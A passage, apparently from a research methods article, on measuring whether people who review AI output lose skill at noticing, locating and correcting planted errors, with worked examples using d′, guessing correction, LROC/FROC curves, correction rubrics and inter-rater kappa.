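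The experts were reluctant to disagree with the AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it too much, because it makes sense to want good evidence before flagging an item when most items are clean. With 80 clean items and 26 faulty ones, a person with a d′ of 1.13 would make the fewest mistakes overall with a c of about 1.0. The experts flagged more readily than that, which would be sensible if they considered a missed error worse than a false alarm.

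Both figures need some caution because they come from rates pooled across all 12 experts. Two reviewers could each have a d′ of 1.35, even if one is very cautious about flagging (c = 1) and the other very quick to flag (c = −1). The cautious one would have a hit rate of 37 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and the other would have 95 and 63 percent. Their average rates, about 66 and 34 percent, give a d′ of only 0.84. If the experts' criteria varied, their typical sensitivity was probably higher than 1.13. It is better to calculate d′ and c for each person and then average them, as *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* does for its human participants.

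The scores counted as clean could also be up to a point away from the reference. The experts agreed with one another only moderately before seeing the AI's scores, so some of their false alarms may have been reasonable differences of opinion about teaching. A test built from passages like the clinic's largely avoids this problem, because the figure of 90 percent is wrong whatever the reviewer's opinions.

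The experts rarely revised their own ratings. They changed 21 percent of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad score without changing their own rating. But the experts had recorded their own judgments before they saw the AI's scores, so keeping a rating doesn't mean they failed to correct an error they had noticed. Suppose an expert gives a video 4 for factual accuracy, sees a planted score of 2, disagrees with it and keeps her 4. She has noticed the error, and her rating may well be right, in which case changing it would make it worse. To score correction, the researchers would have had to ask the experts what the AI's score should have been.

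### Losing skill or gaining trust

In a deskilling study, a falling hit rate can mean two different things. The table shows a group that starts with Ben's scores and two possible sets of scores for that group after a year of working with AI.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| After, if criterion rises | 57% | 12% | 1.35 | 0.50 |
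| After, if sensitivity falls | 57% | 43% | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Both outcomes let the same number of errors through. If only the criterion has risen, the group can still tell good output from bad as well as before, but it requires more evidence before it objects, most likely because it has come to trust AI output more. Teaching these people to recognize errors would target an ability that hasn't declined. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar case in factories, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and remedies designed for that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were declining.

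Studies of Bad News, a game meant to help people resist misinformation, show that a change in criterion can easily be mistaken for a change in skill. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that in all but two cases the game made players more willing to call news false without making them better at telling true news from false. By contrast, in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training in recognizing AI-generated images did improve analysts' skill, raising their d′ by 0.36, while the change in c (−0.12) was not statistically significant.

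A comparable shift seems to occur when an AI asks questions before it answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Each person got three AI answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For half of the participants, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences. These people accepted 76 percent of the sound answers and 52 percent of the faulty ones unchanged. The others accepted 61 percent of the sound answers and 39 percent of the faulty ones. If any request for a change counts as a flag, d′ was about 0.66 with the questions and 0.56 without them, and c was about 0.38 with them and 0 without.

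Part of that shift may have nothing to do with errors, since the questions let the AI match its answers to people's preferences, which left them less to change. The participants also didn't report more general trust in the assistant, although they felt it understood them better. A rise in c is a change in behavior, and calling it trust is an interpretation. The effort of responding can also raise c, as Beck and colleagues' experiment suggested, and so can a belief that errors are rare. People who have used an accurate AI for a year may reasonably expect few errors and bring that expectation to a test in which half of the passages are faulty. Telling everyone the true proportion of faulty passages would make the groups' expectations more similar, but it would also hide some of the trust the researcher may want to measure.

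*Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, which found the same pattern in new data, cautions that players may only have changed how they used the rating scale. With graded answers, a person might mean something different by "probably faulty" after a year but still send back the same passages. A researcher can guard against this by also asking for a concrete decision, such as whether to send the passage to patients.

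A stable d′ is convincing only if the study could have detected a fall. With 20 faulty and 20 clean passages, the standard error of Ben's d′ is roughly 0.43, so the margin of error for one person is almost as large as many weak readers' scores. The average for a reasonably sized group is much more precise. A fall in d′ doesn't always mean that people have lost knowledge, because skimming also makes it harder to tell faulty passages from clean ones.

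### Noticing without being asked

Asking people "Does this passage contain an error?" alerts them that it might, so a test built around this question measures prompted noticing, which is what people can do when they are looking for errors. Nobody asks the question at work, so a clinic employee has to become suspicious of the 90 percent figure while thinking about which patients to invite for a second test. This is spontaneous noticing, and people could lose the habit of it while remaining fully able to find errors when asked.

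Zheng and colleagues came fairly close to measuring it. Their instructions never mentioned errors but asked participants to check each answer against the stated requirements. Participants could accept an answer or choose parts to change and write a request to the assistant. Those whose AI asked no questions named the planted violation in their requests for 38 percent of the faulty answers, compared with 30 percent for those whose AI asked questions. At the end, the researchers explained each violation and asked participants whether they had noticed it. The two groups said they had noticed 50 and 40 percent of the violations, or 73 and 63 percent when cases where they had only suspected a problem are included.

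The highest figures may overstate how often people noticed an error, so the gap between them and the lowest figures may not consist only of noticing that went unreported. The participants had just learned what was wrong, and it is easy to believe afterwards that one had suspected it. The researchers also asked this question only about faulty answers. Without asking it about sound ones, they could not calculate a false-alarm rate for suspicion, and someone who claimed to have suspected everything would look very perceptive.

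Still, participants behaved very differently when they said they had noticed the violation. They left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 percent of those cases, compared with 90 percent of the cases where they reported only a suspicion and 92 percent of those where they reported noticing nothing. Vague suspicion, if it was real, rarely led them to act. A yes/no measure based on their decisions would therefore count nearly all the cases of suspicion as cases where nothing was noticed. If long use of AI turns confident objections into vague suspicions, graded answers could show the change before people stop suspecting anything.

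Even a modest hint can change how people review AI output. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found in two online experiments that the information people received before checking AI-extracted data affected how well they detected errors. In an experiment on AI-assisted writing tasks, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had some participants identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan before they judged its draft. This reduced overreliance without making the work feel more demanding. A prompted test may similarly lead people to check AI output when they no longer do so on their own, and so miss the change that a deskilling study is meant to detect.

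A study can measure both prompted and unprompted noticing if the unprompted task comes first. For example, participants might prepare a letter to patients using several AI-written passages, one or two of which contain an error, and have a chance to comment on each passage. Unnecessary objections to the clean passages would give the false-alarm rate. The errors have to be noticeable, because unprompted noticing can be very rare. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, only 1 of 21 people identified an error that contradicted the AI's sources, while 6 identified a broken requirement, so the main study used only broken requirements.

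Repeating the unprompted task is harder. Once people have taken a test with planted errors, they will probably look for them when they return a year later. A comparison group that takes the same tests will be equally alert, so the groups remain comparable, but neither group's second score will reflect ordinary work very well. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to AI use, wait a year, and give the unprompted task only then. That requires more participants, because nobody's score can be compared with their own earlier one.

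### Hesitation and rereading

People can react to an error without reporting it. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Logan and Crump (2010) had skilled typists type words while a computer corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When asked about errors, the typists tended to judge by what the screen showed, taking credit for the corrected words and accepting blame for the inserted errors. However, their typing slowed down after errors that the computer had corrected but not after errors that it had inserted.

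If Logan and Crump had measured noticing by whether typists slowed down, they would have concluded that typists noticed errors they didn't report and missed errors they did report. The researchers took this mismatch between slowing and reporting as evidence of two detection processes, one that monitors keystrokes and another that monitors the screen.

In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) later found that people can even correct errors without reporting them. Participants typed words they heard and then said whether they had made an error, with clear instructions that corrected errors counted. In the first experiment, they reported no error in 19 percent of the cases where they had used backspace, and in the second, 10 percent. The second experiment had a clearer answer format and a separate question about corrections, but most participants still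 left some corrections unreported. Participants also sometimes claimed to have attempted a correction when they had not pressed backspace.

These findings come from people monitoring their own typing, so they apply only loosely to people who read AI output. Readers slow down and reread a sentence when something seems off, but also when it is long, contains an unfamiliar word or includes a figure worth remembering. Total time is an especially crude measure. Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference in review time between sound and faulty answers among participants whose AI asked questions, even though these participants later said they had noticed 40 percent of the violations.

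Hesitation therefore can't count as noticing. A researcher who wants to use it should record it separately and compare the time people spend on the same sentence with and without the planted error. In the clinic passage, one group would see the planted "90 percent" and the other "about 8 percent". If the first group rereads the sentence more often but rarely flags it, the error is affecting how they read without leading them to object. If people hardly look at the sentence, they may be missing the error because they skim. Eye-tracking or a display that reveals one sentence at a time could provide this data, though the display would change how people read.

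## Scoring whether people find where the error is

In the procedure above, everyone chooses the sentence they think is most likely to be wrong in every passage. To score those choices, a researcher has to decide how large a piece of text people choose and how close to the error a choice must be to count as correct. Both decisions change how often a guess succeeds.

### Units and guesses

The unit that people mark as wrong could be a word, a sentence, a line of code, a reasoning step or an image region. A single random guess is right 10 percent of the time among 10 sentences and 25 percent of the time among 4 blocks of text. The clinic passage has five sentences, so a reviewer who picks one at random has a 20 percent chance of finding the planted error.

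A simple formula corrects for this. Suppose a person really locates a share k of the errors and guesses at the rest, with a chance g of being right. The share of correct answers, p, is then k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

After correcting for guessing, someone who is right 55 percent of the time has located 50 percent of the errors if there were 10 sentences to choose from (0.45/0.90), but only 40 percent if there were 4 blocks (0.30/0.75).

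People rarely guess blindly, though. In the 71-word clinic passage, a reviewer who suspects an altered figure has only eight figures to choose from, so a lucky guess is more likely than the word count suggests. Conclusions may also attract suspicion even when they are right. A researcher can estimate g for each item by asking people in a pilot study to choose the most suspicious sentence in the original, error-free passage. If 30 percent of them choose the fourth sentence when it correctly says "about 8 percent", g for that item is nearer 0.30 than 0.20.

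Sentences are usually the best unit for scoring location in prose. Smaller units are harder to guess correctly, but they lead to disagreements about where the error starts and ends. One reviewer might underline "90", another "a 90 percent chance" and a third everything after "therefore", although all three have found the same error.

### Near misses, multiple symptoms and omissions

*Helping Our Own* (Dale and Kilgarriff, 2011) dealt with the boundary problem by scoring edits at three levels, in a contest for software that corrects English by non-native speakers. Programs from six teams worked on extracts from research papers, for which copy-editors had recorded 1,057 changes. For detection, a program's edit only had to overlap with the copy-editor's. For recognition, it had to start and end at the same characters, and for correction it also had to match one of the accepted fixes. The best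 F-scores at the three levels were 0.28, 0.24 and 0.21. An F-score combines the share of a program's edits that were right with the share of errors it found, and a perfect score is 1.

Detection, as the contest defines it, is a lenient form of localization, since a program got no credit for judging that an extract contained an error somewhere. Lenient scoring also suits people, because someone who underlines one word too many still knows where the error is. The scorer should count each planted error once, however many marks a person uses for it. In Dale and Kilgarriff's scheme, a program got no credit for recognition if it split one of the copy-editor's changes into two, which they list as a flaw.

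Images have no natural units, so researchers count a mark as correct if it falls within a set distance of the target. In *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* (2024), three people searched simulated breast images for a 3-mm sphere. The researchers accepted any choice within 2 mm of its centre, the sphere's radius plus 0.5 mm to allow for imprecise selection. In *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images*, a mark had to lie within three quarters of the lesion's diameter from its centre, and no more than 3 mm away. A more generous rule can only raise the raw score, so researchers should fix the rule before they see any answers and use the same rule for every group and test date.

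A single error can also show up in more than one place. If the researcher had changed the 99 in the clinic passage to 9 and left the original "about 8 percent" in the next sentence, a reader would calculate 50 percent (9/18). The reader could tell that the two sentences conflict, but not which one the researcher had altered. The scorer should then accept either sentence and set the chance of a lucky guess at 40 percent, or drop the item. But when one mistaken step leads to further wrong results, as in the step-by-step solutions that Tyen and colleagues collected, the scorer can accept only the first wrong step, provided the instructions ask for it.

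When the error is an omission, there is no text to underline. For example, without its third sentence, the clinic passage would not mention false positives, and a reviewer might reasonably point either to the gap or to the conclusion that has lost its support. Dale and Kilgarriff recorded a missing word as an empty span at the point where it belonged. A test for people can offer the gaps between sentences as choices, and should do so in every passage so that the option doesn't reveal which passages have omissions.

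### Flags raised for the wrong reason

Imagine a fifth reviewer, Eve, who sends the clinic passage back because she can't believe that a test would be positive for 99 healthy people. She sees nothing wrong with the 90 percent. Her flag counts as a hit because the passage does contain an error, but only by coincidence. *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* describes the same problem in radiology. A radiologist overlooks a cancer but marks a harmless spot on the same image, and the two mistakes cancel out if the researcher records only whether the radiologist called the image abnormal.

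Eve should keep her hit in the noticing score and get no credit for localization. The false-alarm rate already allows for unfounded objections, because people raise them to clean passages too. Someone who flags half of all passages at random and then picks one of five sentences at random has a d′ of 0, which is correct. If only flags with the right sentence counted as hits, that person's hit rate would be 10 percent against a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. The resulting d′ of −1.28 would look as if they systematically mistook good passages for bad ones.

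### One mark or several

Radiology has two standard ways to combine people's judgments of whether something is wrong and where it is. One, the localization ROC (LROC) curve, is for tests in which people mark one place per item. As *The FROC paradigm and visual search* explains, the radiologist rates how likely the image is to contain at least one lesion, then marks the most suspicious region. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, as in an ordinary ROC curve, and the vertical axis is the share of faulty items that the person both flagged and located correctly.

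For example, suppose each of the 20 faulty and 20 clean passages that Ben rated has five sentences. Ben picks the sentence with the error in 4 of the 8 faulty passages he rated certainly faulty, 2 of the 7 he rated probably faulty, 1 of the 3 he rated probably sound and neither of the 2 he rated certainly sound.

| Ratings that count as a flag | Clean passages flagged | Faulty passages flagged | Faulty passages flagged and located |
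|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly faulty | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Certainly or probably faulty | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| All except certainly sound | 55% | 90% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Plotting the last column against the first column of percentages gives the LROC curve. The curve never rises above 35 percent, however freely Ben flags passages, because he chose the wrong sentence in the other 13 faulty passages. The area under it is 0.31, compared with 0.80 for his ordinary ROC curve. Someone who guessed at both questions would have an LROC area of 0.10, so Ben locates errors better than chance, but he is much better at telling whether a passage contains one.

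The LROC area falls if Ben gets worse at either noticing or locating errors. That is acceptable for comparing two scanners, but a deskilling study needs to measure the two skills separately. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports separate sensitivities for cases and locations, but its location score requires a positive rating as well as the right place, so it still depends partly on noticing. Ben's location score can instead count all 20 faulty passages, whether or not he said they contained an error. He located the error in 7 of them, which is 35 percent, or 19 percent after correcting for guessing.

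Even that score depends somewhat on whether people notice the error, since those who think a passage is sound may choose a sentence carelessly. The separate locating test suggested earlier avoids this problem because people know that the passage contains one error.

If a document may contain several errors, people should be able to mark as many places as they like and rate each mark. *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* traces the term "free-response" to a hearing study from 1961, in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone in noise, without knowing how many tones to expect. A free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots the share of all errors that a person marked against the average number of false marks per document.

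Suppose Dan reviews 10 long reports with 20 planted errors and marks 16 places, 12 of which are errors. He has found 60 percent of the errors, with 0.4 false marks per report. He felt certain about 9 of his marks, and 8 of those were on errors. Counting only those 9 gives a second point on the curve, at 40 percent of errors found and 0.1 false marks per report.

*EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* notes that the FROC curve's horizontal axis has no upper limit, so the area under the curve is hard to interpret. It therefore uses the alternative FROC curve, which has the same vertical axis but shows the share of cases with at least one false mark on the horizontal axis. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* also weights the nodules so that every patient counts equally. In a test of AI output, such weights would stop a report with eight errors from counting eight times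 as much as a report with one.

In long documents, some marks that look false may point to real errors that the AI model made and the researcher overlooked. Someone who doesn't know the reviewer's group should check these marks before they count against the reviewer.

The choice between the two methods depends mainly on what people were asked to do. In *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (2021), the software could mark any number of suspected liver tumors on a scan, but the doctors marked only the most suspicious finding. The researchers therefore used an LROC analysis, which counted only the software's most confident mark. Most passages in the test proposed here have at most one planted error, so one mark per passage is enough for them.

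### Noticing without locating

Radiologists produced a pattern similar to Ben's scores after a brief look at mammograms. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed breast-imaging specialists a pair of mammograms for half a second and then an outline of the breasts. The radiologists clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality, even if they thought there was none, and then rated the case on a scale from clearly abnormal to clearly normal.

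When both images came from the same woman, 14 radiologists told abnormal cases from normal ones with an average d′ of 1.14. The abnormal region covered 18 percent of the breast on average, and their clicks landed on it 21 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. In a second experiment, 15 radiologists saw one breast at a time. Their d′ was 1.16, and their clicks were again not significantly more accurate than chance, which was 6 percent for these images.

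The second experiment also included images of the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other breast. Radiologists could distinguish these from images of women without cancer, with a d′ of 0.59, although the images contained no lesion. Evans and colleagues concluded that radiologists respond to a signal spread throughout the tissue. A later study, *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), reports that 23 radiologists could sense abnormality in mammograms taken before any overt signs of cancer appeared.

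Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubted that radiologists who detect a lesion have no idea where it is. They pointed out that a result not significantly above chance doesn't prove that people are guessing, and that a click just outside a lesion counts as a complete failure. In their own study, 12 experienced readers saw 160 single-breast mammograms for a quarter of a second or a full second. Half of the mammograms contained one distinct mass.

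In the hardest condition, where readers saw dense breast tissue for a quarter of a second, their d′ was only 0.44. But when they detected a mass, they clicked on it 10.8 percent of the time, significantly more often than the 4.4 percent expected by chance. Accepting clicks in a zone around the mass raised the figure to 20.4 percent and the chance rate to 9.1 percent. After the correction for guessing, the figure still rose from about 7 to 12 percent, so the wider zone included real near misses as well as more lucky guesses. On one image, three readers clicked on the same harmless feature, so they had probably objected to the wrong thing, as Eve did.

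Carrigan and colleagues also asked how many cases of detection without localization could be lucky guesses. Their method imagines an observer who always knows the location of anything she really detects. Applied to Ben's flags, it works as follows:

1. The imaginary observer really notices n errors and flags 25 percent of the remaining faulty passages by luck, which is the rate at which Ben flags clean ones. Her hits are n + 0.25(20 − n).
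2. Setting this equal to Ben's 15 hits gives n = 13.3, so about 1.7 of her hits are luck.
3. She chooses the wrong sentence in four fifths of those, or about 1.3 passages.

Ben flagged 9 faulty passages without choosing the right sentence, far more than luck would explain. (The formula printed in the paper seems to contain a misprint, because it doesn't match the paper's description of the method. Under that formula, most hits would count as luck for a reader with no false alarms.) In the dense images, Carrigan and colleagues found no more detection without localization than luck would produce. They may have found slightly more in the easier images, but had too few cases for a reliable test.

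The two groups used different images, which may explain much of the disagreement. Evans and colleagues' images included tissue distortions without a distinct mass, and the healthy breasts contained nothing to locate. A wrong number in an otherwise sound passage is more like a distinct mass, so people who notice it will probably have some idea where it is. A report that is vague or badly argued throughout might give readers only a general sense that something is wrong. These experiments show that people can notice something is wrong without being able to locate it, but not how often this happens in ordinary checking, where people spend much longer than half a second on a report.

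### Pointing to the error and explaining it

*Overview of NLPTEA-2020 Shared Task for Chinese Grammatical Error Diagnosis* (Rao, Yang and Zhang, 2020) describes a contest for software that diagnoses errors in learners' Chinese. The contest scored noticing as well as location, using 1,457 short passages, of which 1,150 contained errors. For detection, a program only had to mark whether a passage contained an error. It then had to identify the types of error, such as a missing word or wrong word order, and give the exact position of each. It could also suggest corrections for missing and wrongly chosen words. The best F-scores were 0.91 for detection, 0.67 for type, 0.40 for position and 0.19 for correction. One entry scored 0.81 for detection and zero for position.

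These levels are a good model for scoring people, but the F-score is a poor measure of noticing. A program that flagged every passage would have scored 0.88 for detection. The winner, with 0.91, flagged 98 percent of the faulty passages but also 61 percent of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. Another entry had an F-score of only 0.85 but was better at telling faulty passages from sound ones. It flagged 75 percent of the faulty passages and just 4 percent of the sound ones, for a d′ of about 2.4.

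The position score had a different drawback, because it combined finding an error with classifying it. A program that marked exactly the right characters but called a word-order error a missing word got no credit for position. A person can likewise point to the right sentence without being able to say what is wrong with it. If the location score required a good explanation, people who had become worse at explaining errors would seem to have become worse at finding them.

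Explanations are worth scoring separately when the unit people mark is large enough to contain something else they could object to. A reviewer might choose the fourth sentence of the clinic passage because it doesn't say which disease it means. Having her write one sentence about what is wrong would show whether she had found the planted error. Explanations also matter if the reviewer's job includes telling a colleague or the AI model what to fix. They add little when people mark a single number and the study tests only whether they can find errors.

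People should be asked to explain their choices only after they have made all of them, so that the writing doesn't influence which sentences they pick. Two raters who don't know each person's group can then compare each explanation with a list of acceptable answers. For the clinic passage, "far too high for such a rare disease" should be enough.

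## Scoring whether the correction is right

Carol and Dan both found the false figure in the clinic passage, but Carol changed 90 percent to 1 percent and Dan changed it to about 8 percent. Those two answers are easy to score, but other reviewers might write "one in twelve", delete the sentence, or correct the figure but make another one wrong. The researcher needs a rule for each of these cases before seeing any answers.

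### Matching a reference answer

The quickest method is to compare each correction with a reference answer, usually the text before the researcher planted the error. This works for a single number if the answer key includes every acceptable form. If the AI model originally wrote "about 8 percent", for example, "8.3 percent" and the more exact "one in twelve" are also right. Answers from a pilot study are a good source of acceptable forms.

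Correct fixes to computer code vary even more. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) gives an example from a program that handles image files. The developer had fixed a bug by changing a condition from "more than 1" to "more than 2". An automatically generated fix kept "more than 1" and added "and not 2", which is equivalent for whole numbers. A scorer who accepted only the developer's exact fix would mark the generated one wrong.

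The reference can also contain unnecessary changes. *Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems* (2021) found that 37 percent of the changes programmers had saved as part of a bug fix were unrelated to the bug. Someone who made only the necessary changes would match such a reference poorly.

Text-similarity scores give partial credit for words shared with the reference, which can rank people in the wrong order. Ann's unchanged clinic passage shares nearly all of its 71 words with the correct version, so it would score close to perfect despite the error. A reviewer who rewrote the passage accurately in her own words would score much lower. Similarity is more useful for measuring how much a reviewer changed the passage she received.

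### Running tests on corrected code

A researcher can run corrected code and check what it does, so the wording of the fix doesn't matter. But the result can be wrong if the tests are too strict or too weak.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that researchers use to compare AI models. In one problem, a web form crashes when someone enters a very large year. The only stated requirement is to stop the crash, but the test also requires the program to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, such tests are usually too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change.

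In Aggarwal and Hu's study, two AI judges flagged 23 percent of the 500 problems as having tests of this kind. The researchers then had an AI model loosen those tests and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed. This time 61 percent passed, though some of these may be wrong fixes that passed only because the tests had become too easy. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the fixes that had failed those tests passed.

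Weak tests can let wrong fixes pass. Aggarwal and Hu describe earlier work in which about 20 percent of the fixes that had passed the original tests failed stronger ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found wrong fixes among those that passed every test, and many suspicious ones that nobody could judge because the problem description was too vague. People in a skill test therefore need a full description of what the code should do.

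Expert reviewers apply a broader standard than tests do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments. Maintainers can also reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't suit the project, so this share is not an error rate. A study of correction skill should ask experts separately whether the fix works and whether they like it.

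### Measuring distance from the right answer

A correction can be scored by how far it is from the right answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this method to score how well 1,339 Greek teachers revised a bad mark. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system, and a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and others saw one with only one correct answer, so it was 2. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved, and the score was its distance from the fair mark.

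A teacher who left the 5 alone would be 3 points off. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points off on average, which removed 54 percent of the error. Those who believed an AI had given it ended up 1.59 points off, which removed 47 percent. After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the 5 was too generous, the two groups ended up about 1.9 and 1.8 points off, and the difference was not statistically significant.

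Different patterns of correction can produce the same average distance from the fair mark. If the fair mark is 8, an average distance of 1.5 could mean that half of the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it at 5, or that everyone moved it to 6.5. The share of teachers who gave exactly the fair mark and the share who changed nothing would distinguish the two cases. Distance also counts a 7 and a 9 as equally wrong, although the 9 is an overcorrection. Keeping the plus or minus sign would show this, but then a 6 and a 10 would give an average error of zero. Goulas and colleagues analysed the data with and without the sign, and also with the fair mark shifted by a point, and got consistent results.

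The score also depends on whether error is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, Carol's 1 percent is far better than the original 90, because it cuts the distance from the right answer from about 82 points to 7. As a ratio, it is hardly better, because the planted figure was about 11 times the right answer and hers is about an eighth of it. A clinic that believed her might skip a second test. The researcher should choose the scale based on what a wrong figure would lead people to do.

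Answers that aren't numbers can also be scored by how far they are from the right one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people in Germany went through a simulated social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. They had to report each illegal post under the right provision of German law. Two thirds of them had help from an AI that was wrong about one of the two illegal posts. The researchers scored the chosen provision 0 if it was right, 1 if it was a near miss, 2 if it was related but wrong, and 3 if it was irrelevant.

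One version of the AI recommended a single provision, and the other gave arguments for and against several. When the AI was wrong, 46 percent of people with the first version chose the right provision, compared with 74 percent with the second. Distances were also smaller with the second version, but this partly repeats the same result, since every right answer has a distance of 0. Reporting the share of answers at each distance avoids this problem. It also avoids averaging numbers that only rank the answers, because an irrelevant provision isn't necessarily three times as bad as a near miss.

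Somebody has to decide which provisions are close to each other. When Sekwenz and colleagues planned the AI's errors, they classed incitement to crime as a near miss for a post that was really incitement to hatred. For a post that was really incitement to crime, they classed incitement to hatred as overly broad, which is a step further away. If their distance score follows the same classification, the first error counts as 1 point and the second as 2. There may be good legal reasons for this difference, but researchers studying deskilling should settle such questions before anyone takes the test.

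### A rubric with five outcomes

For most corrections to text, and for code that tests can't fully check, a person has to judge the result. A rubric with five outcomes covers nearly everything reviewers do. The table applies it to the clinic passage and to a pair of database commands. A company wants to delete accounts whose owners last logged in before 2025 and owe no money, after saving a copy of all accounts. The AI wrote:

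```
CREATE TABLE backup AS SELECT * FROM accounts;
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < '2025-01-01' AND balance = 0;
```

The researcher then removed everything from "WHERE" to the end of the second command, so that it deletes every account.

| Outcome | Clinic passage | Database commands |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Leaves 90 percent | Leaves the second command as it is |
| Wrong change | Writes 1 percent | Deletes the accounts that people still use |
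| Partial repair | Writes "much less than 90 percent" | Restores the login condition but not the one about money |
| Full repair | Writes "about 8 percent" | Restores both conditions |
| Full repair with a new error | Writes "about 8 percent" but changes the 99 to 100 | Restores both conditions but removes the backup |

Only a full repair without a new error counts as a correction. The other four outcomes are still worth reporting, because a group that used to leave difficult errors alone and now replaces them with false statements has become more dangerous, even if its correction rate is the same. The outcomes shouldn't be converted to points from 0 to 4, though, because how bad each one is depends on the task. Losing the backup may be worse than leaving out one condition, but in another task the new error might be trivial.

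Deleting the fourth sentence of the clinic passage fits best under partial repair, because it removes the false claim but also the information the staff needed. Rewording that keeps the meaning doesn't count as a new error.

An automated test can do much of the scoring for the database commands. It could run them on four invented accounts, one for each combination of old or recent login and debt or no debt. The commands should delete only the account with an old login and no debt, and the backup should contain all four. The test needs the account with an old login and a debt to catch the partial repair, and it needs to check the backup to catch the repair with a new error.

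### Blind ratings and agreement

People who rate corrections shouldn't know who wrote them, which group the writer was in, or whether the answer comes from the first or the later test. Otherwise, a rater who expects AI use to weaken skills may judge borderline answers more harshly when they come from AI users. The researcher should type up handwritten answers, remove names and dates, and mix all the answers together. LeadDev, a news site for software engineers, reports that the researchers in METR's study mixed human-written fixes known to be good into the blind review for comparison. A deskilling study can include correct answers from the key in the same way to measure how often raters reject correct work.

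Asking raters to guess where each answer came from is a useful check on blinding. Blinding has worked when their guesses are close to chance, while scores far above or far below chance suggest that raters can tell the answers apart. For *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters saw 18 pairs of treatment plans, each with one plan by an AI and one by an expert, and tried to pick out the AI's. Only 31.5 percent of their guesses were right, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. One rater was right about only 1 of the 18 pairs. That rater could evidently tell the two kinds of plan apart but mistook which was which, so a prejudice for or against AI could still have affected the ratings.

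At least two people should rate each answer independently. Their raw agreement can look better than it is, because raters who call most answers right will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same kind of formula as the correction for guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 corrections right, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would both say "right" 64 percent of the time and both say "wrong" 4 percent of the time, so the expected agreement is 68 percent. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

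Raters who agree on clear examples may agree less on ordinary ones. Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges had a kappa of 0.82 on problems the researchers picked because the right verdict was already known, but only 0.61 on the full set of 500. Raters can practise on sample answers, but a study should report the kappa for its participants' answers. Low agreement also makes a decline harder to detect, because raters' random mistakes obscure differences between groups.

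In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one senior radiologist judged the corrections that two older AI models suggested for radiology reports. The radiologist accepted 95 percent of one model's corrections and 91 percent of the other's. With only one rater, the study couldn't measure whether radiologists would agree on these judgments. Some of the rejected corrections involved specialist terminology or writing habits, and a second radiologist might have accepted them. Both percentages are also conditional scores, because they cover only errors that the models had flagged. Eight human readers looked for errors in some of the same reports, but the study didn't score any corrections by them.

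### Changes that nobody needed

Changing text that was right is the counterpart of a false alarm. It can do more damage, because a colleague can check a flag but may never see the original text. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI-written passages contain an error. A reviewer corrects 80 percent of them, which leaves 10, but also introduces an error into 5 percent of the 950 sound passages, which adds about 48. The review has made the output worse, with about 58 faulty passages instead of 50.

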